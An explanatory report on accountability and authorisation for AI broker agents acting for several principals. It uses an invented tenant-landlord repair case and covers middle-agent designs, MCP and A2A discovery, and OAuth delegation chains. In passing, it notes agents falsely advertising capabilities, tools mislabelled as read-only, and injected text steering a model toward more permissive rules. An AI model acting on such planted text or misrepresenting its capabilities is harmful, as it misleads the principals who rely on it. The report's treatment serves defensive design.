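# AI broker agents that serve several principals: how they work and who answers for them

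## What a broker agent is and what accountability requires

A broker agent is an AI system that takes in requests and information from several people or organisations, decides who should receive what, and often rewrites a message before passing it on. A letting platform, for example, might use one to take a tenant's complaint, collect quotes from contractors and send a quote to the landlord. Estate agents and insurance brokers have long done similar work, and they answer for it to clients, courts and professional bodies. When software does the work, it is less clear who has to explain a message that went wrong, and to whom.

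### Agents, principals and operators

An LLM-based agent combines a large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to text, with software that lets it use tools such as e-mail or a payment system. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses this cycle to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues consider these systems closer to lawyers and sales agents than to earlier digital services, because the user sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it.

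A principal is a person or organisation that authorises an agent to act on its behalf. The counterparty is the party on the other side of an exchange, or that party's agent, and its interests may differ from the principal's. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent. A broker agent, or broker, is an agent that receives information from several principals or tools, chooses where to send it, and may rewrite it first.

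One party can hold two of these positions. A tenant and a landlord who use the same broker are both its principals, and they are also each other's counterparties when they negotiate the date or price of a repair.

The operator doesn't have to be the maker of the model or one of the principals. Cheong and colleagues list the companies that shape what an agent does before a user types anything: one trains the model, one hosts it, one writes the software around it, and others supply tools and data. The user can't see or change most of what these companies contribute.

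### How a broker differs from its neighbours

An assistant with one user can, in principle, resolve conflicts by putting that user's wishes first, but a broker cannot, because the people whose wishes conflict are all its principals. Reid and colleagues note that developers typically train language models for one user and one context, and that the models do not reliably keep several principals' information separate.

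An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and hands them to worker agents. It may direct dozens of them, but they all answer to one organisation. According to *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents, the orchestrator decides who does what, receives all the results and settles whatever is unclear, and the principal above it can settle anything it cannot. The paper contrasts this with the case of two engineers, Alice and Bob. Alice's agent starts to fix a security bug in two files while Bob's agent starts to reorganise the same files, and nobody has the authority to give both agents an order.

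Qian and colleagues argue that the absence of a common superior has three consequences. To resolve a disagreement, the principals must negotiate a settlement, apply a policy they agreed beforehand, or turn to an arbiter both accept. Each principal must allow for the possibility that the other's agent is faulty or misreports. Each also needs a way to check afterwards what happened outside its own organisation. Their analysis concerns several agents with one principal each. With a broker, the same difficulty arises within a single agent, which has to follow Alice's and Bob's instructions at once.

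A router only forwards. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found routers in use that direct a customer's query to a specialist agent. The handoff, the point at which one agent passes information or a task to another, usually happens once, and the router passes on the original text whole. That leaves little room for misunderstanding. A broker that summarises gives up this protection in exchange for a shorter and more convenient message. (A matchmaker, which introduces two parties and then steps aside, avoids the problem in another way.)

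The same consultations suggest that brokers between organisations are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues found few firms that coordinated several agents by design, and none that deliberately connected agents across business functions through explicit protocols. However, they spoke only to a selection of companies and describe the market as changing quickly.

### An invented repair

The following case is invented, and so are its figures.

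Ana rents a house from Ben, and it needs a repair. Both deal with a broker that a letting platform runs on another company's model. Ana tells the broker in confidence that she has asthma. Ben authorises up to $8,000 and has a private ceiling of $9,000.

The contractor's agent quotes $7,400, excluding asbestos removal in a note to an attachment. The broker summarizes the quote, leaving out the exclusion, and sends the summary to Ben's approval agent, a separate program that accepts or rejects spending for him. The price is $600 below Ben's limit, and his agent approves it without checking the original quote.

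The crew starts work, finds asbestos and stands idle, which costs $1,200. Ana's six nights in a hotel cost another $900, bringing the total loss to $2,100.

A clear quote, a faithful summary or a check of the original by Ben's agent would have prevented it. No one in the story lies, and the approval stays within the amount Ben authorised.

### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

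In everyday speech, people use "responsible" for nearly every connection a person can have to a loss like this one, but a party can have one of these connections without the others.

Causing a harm means doing, or failing to do, something without which it would not have happened. The contractor's agent, the broker and Ben's approval agent each meet that test, but it is a weak one. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of how several disciplines use these terms, repeats an example from the public administration scholar Dubnick. A passenger on a bus leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody would demand an explanation from the passenger for it.

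Responsibility has a forward-looking and a backward-looking sense. In the forward-looking sense, it is a task that someone has taken on. If the platform agreed to pass quotes to landlords, doing so properly is its responsibility even if nothing has gone wrong. In the backward-looking sense, responsibility links a failure to someone's conduct, and it depends on their ability, knowledge and intention as well as on whether they caused the failure. A party that is responsible in this second sense may still not deserve blame. The crew's decision to stop work led directly to the idle time, but stopping was right because they had found asbestos.

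Someone is accountable when they must explain conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Cranefield and Oren describe a standard planning chart that business managers use to separate accountability from responsibility. In the chart, several people may share responsibility for doing a piece of work, but exactly one is accountable for it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a penalty. An insurer can owe money for a loss it did nothing to cause, and a company can owe a full explanation without owing any money. Which party to the repair would be liable depends on contracts and on the law, which differs between countries.

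*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models, criticizes writers for treating accountability as interchangeable with liability, transparency or explainability. It calls liability without accountability "punishment without proof", meaning that someone pays but no one establishes what happened. That would be a poor outcome for Ben and Ana even if they received the money, since the broker could drop the next exclusion in the same way.

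### Accountability as a relation

Scholars have not settled on one definition of accountability. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone. Much of the recent work on algorithms nevertheless starts from Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a person, court, parliament or auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

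The accountability relation has three phases. First, the actor gives an account. In the repair example, the platform would produce the contractor's quote with its attachment, the broker's summary and the record of the approval, and explain how the exclusion was lost. Then the forum questions the account. Ben might ask whether the platform ever tested the broker on quotes with exclusions, or why the summary had no link to the original. Finally, the forum judges, and consequences can follow. Besides sanctions, Cranefield and Oren list correcting the error, compensation and steps to prevent a repeat.

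Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone and still obtains redress. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens's definition is more useful for brokers, because the weaker one would count a platform as accountable if it replied courteously to every complaint but never had to change anything.

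The definition also excludes two common substitutes for accountability, transparency and control. Publishing the broker's logs would provide transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one, because someone with standing still has to read the logs and ask about them. Ben's $8,000 limit is a form of control. It restricts spending in advance without requiring anyone to explain anything, and although it worked as designed in the repair, the loss still happened.

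The forum also does not have to be the actor's principal. Courts and professional associations hold people to account who never acted on their behalf, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that a forum can include people whom the conduct did not harm. This matters for Ana, who did not approve the quote and may have no contract with the contractor, but lost six nights at home. She can demand an explanation only if the platform's terms, a regulator or a court gives her a way to do so. If several forums exist, they will apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Ben would ask whether he received the whole quote, while Ana would ask why nobody looked for asbestos before the crew arrived.

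The broker itself might be the actor, but Kun (2025) observes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. Cranefield and Oren want to build agents that can take part in all three phases. In their fictional earthquake scenario, a supply robot arrives hours late after meeting an obstacle that was not on its map. A human operator questions the robot and learns that its map was two hours old, while a rule allowed it to request a new survey only when the map was at least a day old. The operator cuts the threshold to one hour for every robot, so the questioning leads to a correction instead of a punishment.

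An operator could correct a broker in the same way, for instance by requiring every summary to list exclusions. The other consequences don't suit an AI agent well. As Cheong and colleagues point out, it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it, and it cannot pay the $2,100. They also doubt that agents understand their own workings well enough to disclose them honestly. If they are right, the broker's explanation of why it dropped the exclusion would be plausible but unreliable, and the account would have to rest on records made at the time. The accountable actor therefore has to be a person or an organisation. Reid and colleagues likewise write that each agent should have an identifiable responsible party who answers for it.

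### Accountability gaps

An accountability gap exists when someone ought to explain a harm or bear its consequences, but no one can be made to. This excludes bad luck. If a storm takes off Ben's roof, there is no gap, because no one ought to answer for the damage. Philosophers draw finer distinctions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, for example, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

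*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines a personal agent that consumers can run themselves, and gives an everyday example. A user asks the agent to organise project materials and send an update. The agent retrieves documents, writes a summary, picks the recipients and sends confidential material to the wrong group. The fault may lie in the vague request, the agent's planning, the add-on that fetched the documents or the settings that permitted the message. The people whose information leaked may not know whom to ask. This uncertainty becomes a gap only if nobody can resolve it, or if nobody can hold the party at fault to account.

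In government departments, so many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation accountable and let it deal with its own staff. That remedy works less well for a broker, because the contributors belong to different organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability weakens along supply chains and between a system's provider, the organisation that deploys it and its users. It also describes how agents that start other agents lengthen the chain further.

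In the repair, every party can say something true in its own defence. The contractor disclosed the exclusion. The platform can point out that Ben's agent approved the work without checking the original. Ben never saw the note, and the company that made the model had no part in arranging the repair. Chaturvedi and colleagues list the records that let others hold each kind of actor to account, such as evaluation reports for the model's maker, application logs for the developer and audit trails for the deploying organisation. Their list covers a single chain, from an application's model to its users. It does not separately cover a counterparty that brings its own agent, as the contractor does, so Ben and Ana would need records from at least two such chains.

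The case thus has no accountability gap if the platform kept both the quote and the summary, and if Ben and Ana can each compel an explanation from someone with the power to put things right, however long they argue about the bill. Otherwise there is a gap, even if Ben gets his money back. The facts of the repair do not settle who should pay.

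## How brokers connect those who ask with those who provide

The broker had to find a contractor before it could drop the asbestos exclusion from Ana's repair. Computer scientists call this the connection problem. Someone needs a service, someone else can supply it, and neither knows the other exists. Researchers worked out the main solutions in the 1990s, and today's agent protocols reuse most of them.

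*Middle-Agents for the Internet* (Sycara, Decker and Williamson, 1997) uses the term middle-agent for a program that helps a requester find and reach a provider of the service the requester wants. A broker is one kind of middle-agent.

### The path of a request

Klusch and Sycara, in *Brokering and Matchmaking for Coordination of Agent Societies*, set out the messages that pass through a broker:

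1. Each provider sends the broker an advertisement, which describes what the provider can do. The broker stores it.
2. A requester sends the broker a request, along with any preferences about the service.
3. The broker compares the request with the stored advertisements and ranks the providers that fit.
4. The broker sends the job to the best match under a transaction number and notes which requester is waiting for the result.
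5. The provider does the work and returns the result to the broker.
6. The broker looks up the transaction number and passes the result to the requester.

In the repair example, the contractor's agent would have already registered its trade and area with the letting platform. When Ana reports the fault, the broker picks the contractor and asks for a quote. When the quote comes back, the broker passes it to Ben's approval agent.

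The matching in step 3 can be a simple keyword comparison or formal reasoning about whether a request falls within an advertisement. Klusch and Sycara give an example from InfoSleuth, a system that the company MCC built for tasks such as exchanging environmental data. One provider advertises data on contaminated sites in Texas, with fields for the contaminant, the clean-up and the city. A requester wants to know about contaminants at sites in Austin, Texas. The two match because the request stays within the advertised state and uses only fields that the provider lists. This works because all agents in the system describe themselves in a shared vocabulary.

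### Matchmakers, blackboards and facilitators

A matchmaker also stores advertisements and compares requests with them, but it then replies with a ranked list of providers and leaves the requester to choose and contact one. Klusch and Sycara note that this avoids a central bottleneck but requires more direct communication between the parties. With a matchmaker, Ben could look at several contractors before picking one, instead of having to state his conditions in advance and accept a broker's choice.

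A blackboard works the other way round. It collects requests, and providers look through them for work they can do.

KQML, an agent messaging language from the same decade, supported several of these arrangements through a program called a facilitator. *Facilitators and Mediators*, an account of its design, uses the example of an agent A that needs to find out whether a statement is true, an agent B that may have the answer, and a facilitator F. In matchmaking, A sends F a "recommend" message, F replies with B's name, and A asks B directly. If A asks F to broker the question, F puts it to B and forwards the answer to A. If A sends a "recruit" message, F passes the question to B, and B answers A directly. A can also subscribe, in which case F passes on news about the statement when it arrives.

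For a single question, recruiting and brokering differ by only one message. The difference grows if A wants to hear about every later change, because a broker handles each update, while a recruiter is not involved after the introduction. If the platform's broker had only recruited the contractor, the quote and its attachment would have gone straight to Ben's agent.

Agents also have to find the facilitator. Some KQML projects used one central facilitator and gave each agent its address when the agent started. Others placed a facilitator at a conventional address on each local network, and each agent's software registered there automatically.

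### Nine roles

Sycara and colleagues classify middle-agents by who initially knows what the requester wants (its preferences) and what the provider can do (its capabilities). The requester alone may know its preferences, or it may share them with the middle-agent or with everyone. The provider's capabilities may likewise be known to the provider alone, to the provider and the middle-agent, or to everyone. The combinations give nine roles.

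| Who initially knows the preferences | Only the provider knows the capabilities | Provider and middle-agent know the capabilities | Provider, middle-agent and requester know the capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester only | Broadcaster | Front-agent | Yellow pages or matchmaker |
| Requester and middle-agent | Anonymizer | Broker | Recommender |
| Requester, middle-agent and provider | Blackboard | Introducer | Arbitrator |

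In this classification, a broker is the one type of middle-agent that knows both what the requester wants and what providers can do when nobody else does. With a matchmaker, the requester knows both because it sees the providers' advertisements. With a blackboard, the provider knows both. An anonymizer knows only what the requester wants, and a front-agent knows only what providers can do.

As a result, neither party to a brokered exchange can identify the other without the broker's help. This can be useful because a contractor cannot pester tenants they can't identify, and a landlord cannot bypass the platform by phoning the contractor. But Ben also cannot ask the contractor whether the price covers asbestos, and the contractor cannot correct a bad summary without knowing who received it. Anyone who later audits the exchange needs the broker's records to connect the two sides.

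The table describes only the start of an exchange. Klusch and Sycara point out that it leaves out what parties learn over time. The crew, for example, will know Ana's address once they arrive. In their survey's formal specification, the broker also sends the requester's identifier to the provider along with the job. Routing every message through a broker is therefore not enough to keep the parties hidden, which also depends on details such as whether that identifier is a real name or a pseudonym.

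### What happens when part of the system fails

A broker that handles every message can also stop every message. A simple formula illustrates how vulnerable a brokered system is to failures among its parts:

A·p_r·C_r + B·p_m·C_m + N·p_p·C_p

A, B and N are the numbers of requesters, brokers and providers. p_r, p_m and p_p are the probabilities that a single requester, broker (m stands for middle-agent) or provider fails, and C_r, C_m and C_p are the costs of one such failure. Each term is thus the expected loss from one group.

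Suppose a platform has ten contractors' agents, each with a 5% chance of failing on a given day at a cost of $100. Their combined expected loss is $50 a day. If a day without the platform's single broker costs $5,000, a 1% daily chance of the broker failing adds another $50. The broker therefore contributes as much risk as all ten agents together, although it is only a fifth as likely to fail as any one of them.

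A matchmaker avoids most of this if requesters store its answers. They can then keep calling the providers they know while the matchmaker is down, so C_m falls to zero and the middle term disappears. The term still applies to newcomers, who have no stored list, and to requesters whose stored providers have all left.

Cached lists of providers go out of date as providers come and go. Sycara and colleagues compared matchmaking with brokering in experiments, on criteria including load balancing and robustness. They conclude that brokered systems are more vulnerable to certain failures but cope more quickly when the set of available agents changes rapidly. This is because a broker can use a new provider for the next request after it registers, while a requester with an old list keeps calling providers that have left and misses new ones.

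The number of working providers matters because of queues. If requests arrive at random, vary randomly in length and split evenly among providers with separate queues, standard queueing theory gives the average response time as

r = D/(1 − D/(P·N))

Here D is the average time a provider needs for one request, P is the average time between requests, and N is again the number of providers. The fraction D/(P·N) is the share of the time that providers are busy. For example, if D is 15 seconds and P is 10 seconds, three providers are busy half the time and a requester waits 30 seconds. With two providers, the wait doubles to 60 seconds. A single provider would receive 15 seconds of work every 10 seconds, so the queue would grow without end.

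A broker that kept one queue and gave each request to the first free provider would shorten waits to roughly 17 seconds with three providers and roughly 34 seconds with two. It can do this because it sees all the requests, unlike a requester with a private list of providers.

A hybrid system keeps some of the advantages of both brokering and matchmaking. Requesters use the broker while it runs. If it fails, they switch to matchmaking, which gives them the providers' names so they can contact them directly. Work continues, but the privacy the broker provided is lost. A platform that promised to keep its contractors and tenants apart would have to decide in advance whether an outage justifies breaking that promise.

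### Tools and gateways

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, begins much like the 1990s designs. Under *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a program that provides tools, called a server, answers a first request with a list of them. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the inputs it requires. The model reads the list and selects a tool, and the application using the model sends a second request to call it. InfoSleuth compared fields in a shared vocabulary, whereas an MCP application relies on a language model to interpret free text.

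One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. The application around the model therefore has access to more information than any server does. If a letting platform built its broker this way, with the contractor's system as one server and a payment service as another, only the platform's application would have all the information.

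A tool gateway is a clearer case of brokering. AWS's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec* describes a product that puts functions, other software interfaces and MCP servers behind a single address and handles the exchange with each of them, so the caller deals only with the gateway. When two servers behind it each offer a tool named "search", the gateway has to distinguish them, and the MCP specification recommends adding a server identifier to the name.

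Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has required web requests to include the method and the tool's name in their headers, the lines that precede the content. A gateway can therefore route a request using its headers alone. According to Google's *scaling ai agent infrastructure with the mcp stateless updates*, a server rejects a request if its headers and content don't match. Such a gateway could route Ana's message without reading about her asthma, but a broker that summarises the message has to read it.

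### Registries and agents that hire other agents

Registries act as matchmakers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the registry as a central catalogue of publicly accessible servers, still in preview. Its *MCP Registry Aggregators* describes how other services, such as marketplaces with user ratings, can copy the registry's entries into their own databases. A client that searches one of these copies can keep finding servers when the central registry is down, as with the cached matchmaker in the vulnerability formula.

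The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers work that one agent hands to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent's owner publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's identity, address, skills and login requirements, at a fixed path on the owner's website. The fixed path lets a requester that already knows the website find the card, much as KQML's conventional addresses let agents know where to look.

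A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes curated registries, where providers publish their agent cards and requesters search them by skill. The protocol does not prescribe a standard interface for these registries. It also allows a registry to return different cards depending on who is asking. This protects sensitive details, but it means that two landlords with the same leak could receive different lists of plumbers.

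After the match, a requester using A2A sees the remote agent's card, a task number and the task's stages, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Ghumare notes that A2A does not describe what the remote agent calls in its own process. The agent a registry returns may therefore be a broker itself, with subcontractors the requester never learns about.

Some orchestrators choose their agents at run time rather than use a fixed team. In a demonstration in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), an orchestrator searches an Amazon registry for agents that can check compliance with employment law. The registry returns each agent's name, capabilities, evaluation scores and address, but omits drafts and agents that their owners have retired. The orchestrator then calls the agents directly. The registry acts as a matchmaker for the orchestrator, which acts as a broker for a user who has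 no direct contact with the agents it selects. In Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*, the orchestrator also looks up an agent in a registry, but reaches it through a proxy.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) criticises the MCP Registry and A2A's cards for repeating the centralised pattern of earlier directories, which creates single points of authority and failure. The criticism fits registries better than cards, because each owner can host its own card. One response is to keep the central part small. The NANDA Index, which *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares with several other registries, uses records of at most 120 bytes that requesters can cache. It can also redirect a search to another platform.

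Search speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for brokers. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports a prototype that completes a search in 25 milliseconds and handles over 29,000 searches a second. It is harder to know whether the agents in the results have the abilities listed in their descriptions.

### What the early model took for granted

In the 1997 model, a provider that advertises a capability commits to serving the requests that match it. The descriptions that language-model brokers read carry no such guarantee. For example, an MCP server can label a tool as read-only, meaning that the tool changes nothing. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog calls these labels hints and warns that a server can apply this one to a tool that deletes the user's files. Clients must therefore distrust the labels unless they have some other reason to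 trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. The post answers that labels can help decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but that guarantees have to come from controls such as network restrictions.

A2A is stricter about technical features. If an agent's card does not offer push notifications, the agent must return a specific error to anyone who requests them. A2A has no comparable rule for the quality of the work. Ghumare observes that routing agents read the skills section of a card when they decide where to send a job, and he compares the examples in that section to product copy. A contractor could therefore win more work from a language-model broker just by improving the description on its card.

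Agents can also lie outright. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes malicious agents that advertise themselves as financial advisers to attract requests. It proposes a verifiable credential, a digital certificate that others can check, so that an agent appears under "financial adviser" only if a recognised financial authority has vouched for it. Klusch and Sycara had already listed the verification of claimed capabilities among a middle-agent's duties. They also suggested tying each agent's name to the person who deployed it, who would be responsible if it misbehaved. Both measures would help Ben find a qualified contractor and know whom to complain to, but they would not reveal that this particular quote excludes asbestos.

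The model's other assumption is that replies arrive unaltered. In Klusch and Sycara's specification, the broker sends the requester the same result it receives from the provider, and only looks up the address. A language-model broker usually writes a new text, which can leave out something important, as the broker in the repair did.

The earlier researchers used a separate term, mediator, for an intermediary that combines information from several sources into one consistent picture and resolves conflicts between those sources. A language model that condenses three quotes into a comparison is acting as a mediator, even if the platform calls it a broker. Someone who expects it only to deliver messages is also relying, without realising it, on how it summarises them.

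Finally, each job in the specification has one requester, with one identifier and one set of preferences, but Ana's repair has two people on the requesting side. Ana needs the work and has to live with it, while Ben pays for it and sets the limit. After finding the right contractor, the broker still has to establish what Ana and Ben can each authorise.

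## How authority is granted, passed on and withdrawn

Ana can report a fault and choose a time for the visit, but she cannot spend Ben's money. Ben can pay for the repair, but he cannot decide for Ana who learns about her asthma. Before acting on a message, the broker must check who sent it, whom the sender is acting for, what that person may authorise, and whether the authority still holds.

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation establishes what they may do. A password can show that a message came from Ana's account, but not that Ana may accept a $7,400 quote. When an agent sends the message, it is often using someone else's authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, therefore want any service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this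 person has permitted the action.

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority from a principal to the agent that finally acts. Whoever assigns an agent a subtask may not be the ultimate principal (Ferreira, 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*). For example, if the broker tells a payment agent to pay a deposit with Ben's money, the ultimate principal is Ben.

### A delegation chain, step by step

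OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets someone give one online service limited access to their account at another. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. An authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that the calendar service presents to the airline as proof of permission.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends this to chains. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. A program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the principal, and can add an actor token, which identifies the program that will act. The server checks the tokens and can return a new one that identifies both the principal and the program.

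Suppose the contractor wants $1,000 of its $7,400 as a deposit. The payment could then go as follows:

1. Ben signs in to an authorisation server that his bank trusts. The server issues a token that allows the broker to request quotes and spend up to $8,000 on the repair within 14 days.
2. The broker exchanges this token for a narrower one, which covers a single payment of up to $1,000 to this contractor within an hour. It passes the new token to a payment agent.
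3. The payment agent adds its own actor token and exchanges the pair for a token that is valid only at the bank and only for one minute.
4. The bank checks the token and pays.

| Field | Ben's grant | Token the broker passes on | Token the bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal (`sub`) | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Current actor (`act`) | None yet | Broker | Payment agent |
| Earlier actor (nested `act`) | None | None | Broker |
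| Who may act next (`may_act`) | Broker | Payment agent | Nobody |
| Permission | Request quotes, spend up to $8,000 | Pay this contractor up to $1,000 | Pay this contractor up to $1,000 |
| Lifetime | 14 days | 1 hour | 1 minute |

In step 4, the bank checks that the token comes from a server it trusts, is meant for the bank, has not expired and covers the payment. It also checks that Ben owns the account and that the payment agent is one it accepts.

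Under the standard, the bank may base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, including the broker, are listed for information only, so the authorisation server has to stop an untrustworthy broker in step 2. The bank also has to trust the server's record of who took part, because the server writes the history.

The standard leaves dollar limits to the parties. A token's scope is a list of text strings whose meaning each service defines, so the $1,000 limit works only if the server and the bank express it the same way. If the contractor's agent could read Ben's $8,000 limit in a token, the contractor would know how much it could charge. Jones and colleagues advise putting only necessary data in a token, and they require encryption where the program carrying the token should not read its contents.

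### The same payment from a shared account

A platform could avoid these exchanges by giving its broker one service account (a login for a program) with permission to pay on behalf of every landlord. The payment would still go through, but the bank's log would contain less information.

| Method | Entry in the bank's log |
|---|---|
| Shared service account | The platform's account paid the contractor $1,000 |
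| Impersonation | Ben paid the contractor $1,000 |
| Delegation | The payment agent paid the contractor $1,000 for Ben, after receiving the task from the broker |

When a program exchanges Ben's token without adding an actor token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies only Ben, so the bank cannot distinguish the agent from him. If Ben later disputes the payment, it will appear in the log as his own. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents end up with either impersonation or broad, long-lived keys, both of which destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

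The platform could keep its own log that matches each payment to a landlord. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations that build an agent for several principals lose the link to the principal if they don't record which one each task is for. But even a complete log stays inside the platform, so the bank cannot check it, and Ben has to trust the platform unless it signs its records in a way that outsiders can verify.

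A thief can also do more damage with the password to a shared account. If the platform serves 200 landlords with limits of $8,000 each, the account can spend $1.6 million. The token in step 3 can spend only $1,000 and expires after a minute. Withdrawing authority is also less precise with a shared account, because disabling it stops payments for all 200 landlords.

Jones and colleagues note that if the server doesn't authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. Theft is a common enough concern that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued final guidelines in September on protecting tokens from attackers (NIST, 2026). A chain of exchanges also depends on the authorisation server, so no one can pay a deposit while it is down.

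### Authority can only shrink

A delegate may not receive more authority than its delegator holds. If A₀ is the set of actions Ben authorises, A₁ the set the broker may perform and A₂ the set the payment agent may perform, then

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Without this rule, the broker could give a payment agent a $20,000 limit and then ask it to spend money that the broker may not spend. Reid and colleagues go further and recommend giving each delegate only the permissions its task requires. The token exchange standard allows narrower tokens but leaves the policy to the authorisation server, so that server must enforce the rule.

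Checking each token separately does not limit total spending. If the broker gives two payment agents a limit of $8,000 each, neither has more authority than the broker, but together they can spend $16,000. One agent could also use a $1,000 token twice during the minute it is valid. To prevent this, the server or the bank has to keep a running total or make each token valid for one use only.

Combining requests can also grant too much authority. Under the standard, a token that covers several permissions and several services grants every permission at every service. Suppose the broker needs to read the repair history in the platform's archive and make payments at the bank. If it asks for both in one token, it requests four rights, including the right to read Ben's bank records. Two separate tokens would grant only the two rights it needs.

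Ben may also not know who will end up using his authority. Srinivasan notes in a law-school blog post that when an agent picks other companies' agents during a task, no human has chosen that combination. In the repair, Ben authorizes the broker, which then chooses the payment agent. If Ben wants a say in that choice, he has to limit in advance which agents the broker may use, or approve each one as it comes up.

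The broker holds authority from two principals, Ana and Ben, and must not pool it. It may use only Ana's authority to carry out Ana's requests. Otherwise it becomes a confused deputy, a program that is led to use one party's authority for another. Some actions need approval from both principals. If the crew is to enter while Ana is out, she has to agree to the entry and Ben has to agree to the cost. A token exchange takes a single subject token, so the broker would need a token from each principal and a rule to wait until it has both.

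### Turning a task into a scope

A landlord's instructions may not translate fully into the permissions in a token. Ben might write, "Get this fixed properly for under $8,000." The spending limit is easy to encode, but no standard permission corresponds to "properly".

South and colleagues distinguish between limits on resources, such as files, accounts and tools, and limits on tasks, such as drafting a report. Resources are easier to list, and conventional software can keep a folder read-only whatever the language model does. Open-ended tasks are harder to break down into permitted operations. They are easier to describe in plain language, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and South and colleagues conclude that plain-language instructions are not reliable enough to be the only policy.

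One proposal is to combine plain-language instructions with formal rules. For example, a user writes that an agent may use the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones. A language model translates this into a formal rule that lists the permitted folders and blocks one named "financials2023". The user then corrects or approves the rule, and ordinary software enforces it.

The same method can pass limits from one agent to another. In the paper's example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for data, with a plain-English description of what it may access. The accounting agent replies that it interprets this as read-only access to the total amounts and vendor names in one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this interpretation before the work begins. A contractor's agent could restate what Ben had authorised, and any misunderstanding would show up before the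 crew arrived.

The weak point is the translation of the user's instruction into a formal rule. The model can misread the instruction, and the user can overlook the mistake, especially in a long policy. An attacker may insert text that leads the model to write a more permissive rule. Instructions also become outdated as new folders or services appear. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work, so their proposal does not show how often the formal rule matches what the user meant.

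If an agent asks the user about every doubtful case, the frequent requests cause prompt fatigue, in which people approve without reading. It is better to let fixed rules decide routine cases and save questions for unusual or costly ones.

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when its actions are hard to predict. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the result. This second question is pressing for a broker. For example, Ben is allowed to see the repair date and Ana is allowed to see her own medical details, but a message explaining that the date depends on her asthma combines the two.

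### Proposals and their status

South and colleagues want to extend OpenID Connect, a login system built on OAuth, with two new tokens. The user would first log in with an identity provider and register the agent there. The existing ID token would identify the user, and a new agent-ID token would identify the agent and could describe its abilities and limitations. The user would then sign a delegation token, also new, that refers to both and specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check for revocation.

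This builds on software that many services already use, but the authors acknowledge drawbacks. Users might have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider could track what their agents do across services. Verifiable credentials, which a recipient can check without going through one central provider, would protect privacy better but lack some of OpenID Connect's established tools, such as those for revocation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) describes a related design that adds agent identities and checks on delegation chains. It is one author's proposal, although its title describes it as a standard extension.

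The IETF has several drafts in progress. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites 2024 drafts on carrying identity between domains and on agents that act for users. In April 2026, McGuinness argued in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications describe acting parties inconsistently, which forces companies to invent their own conventions. The draft proposes separate fields for the registered software, the authorising principal and the agent using that authority. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and expires on 1 November 2026.

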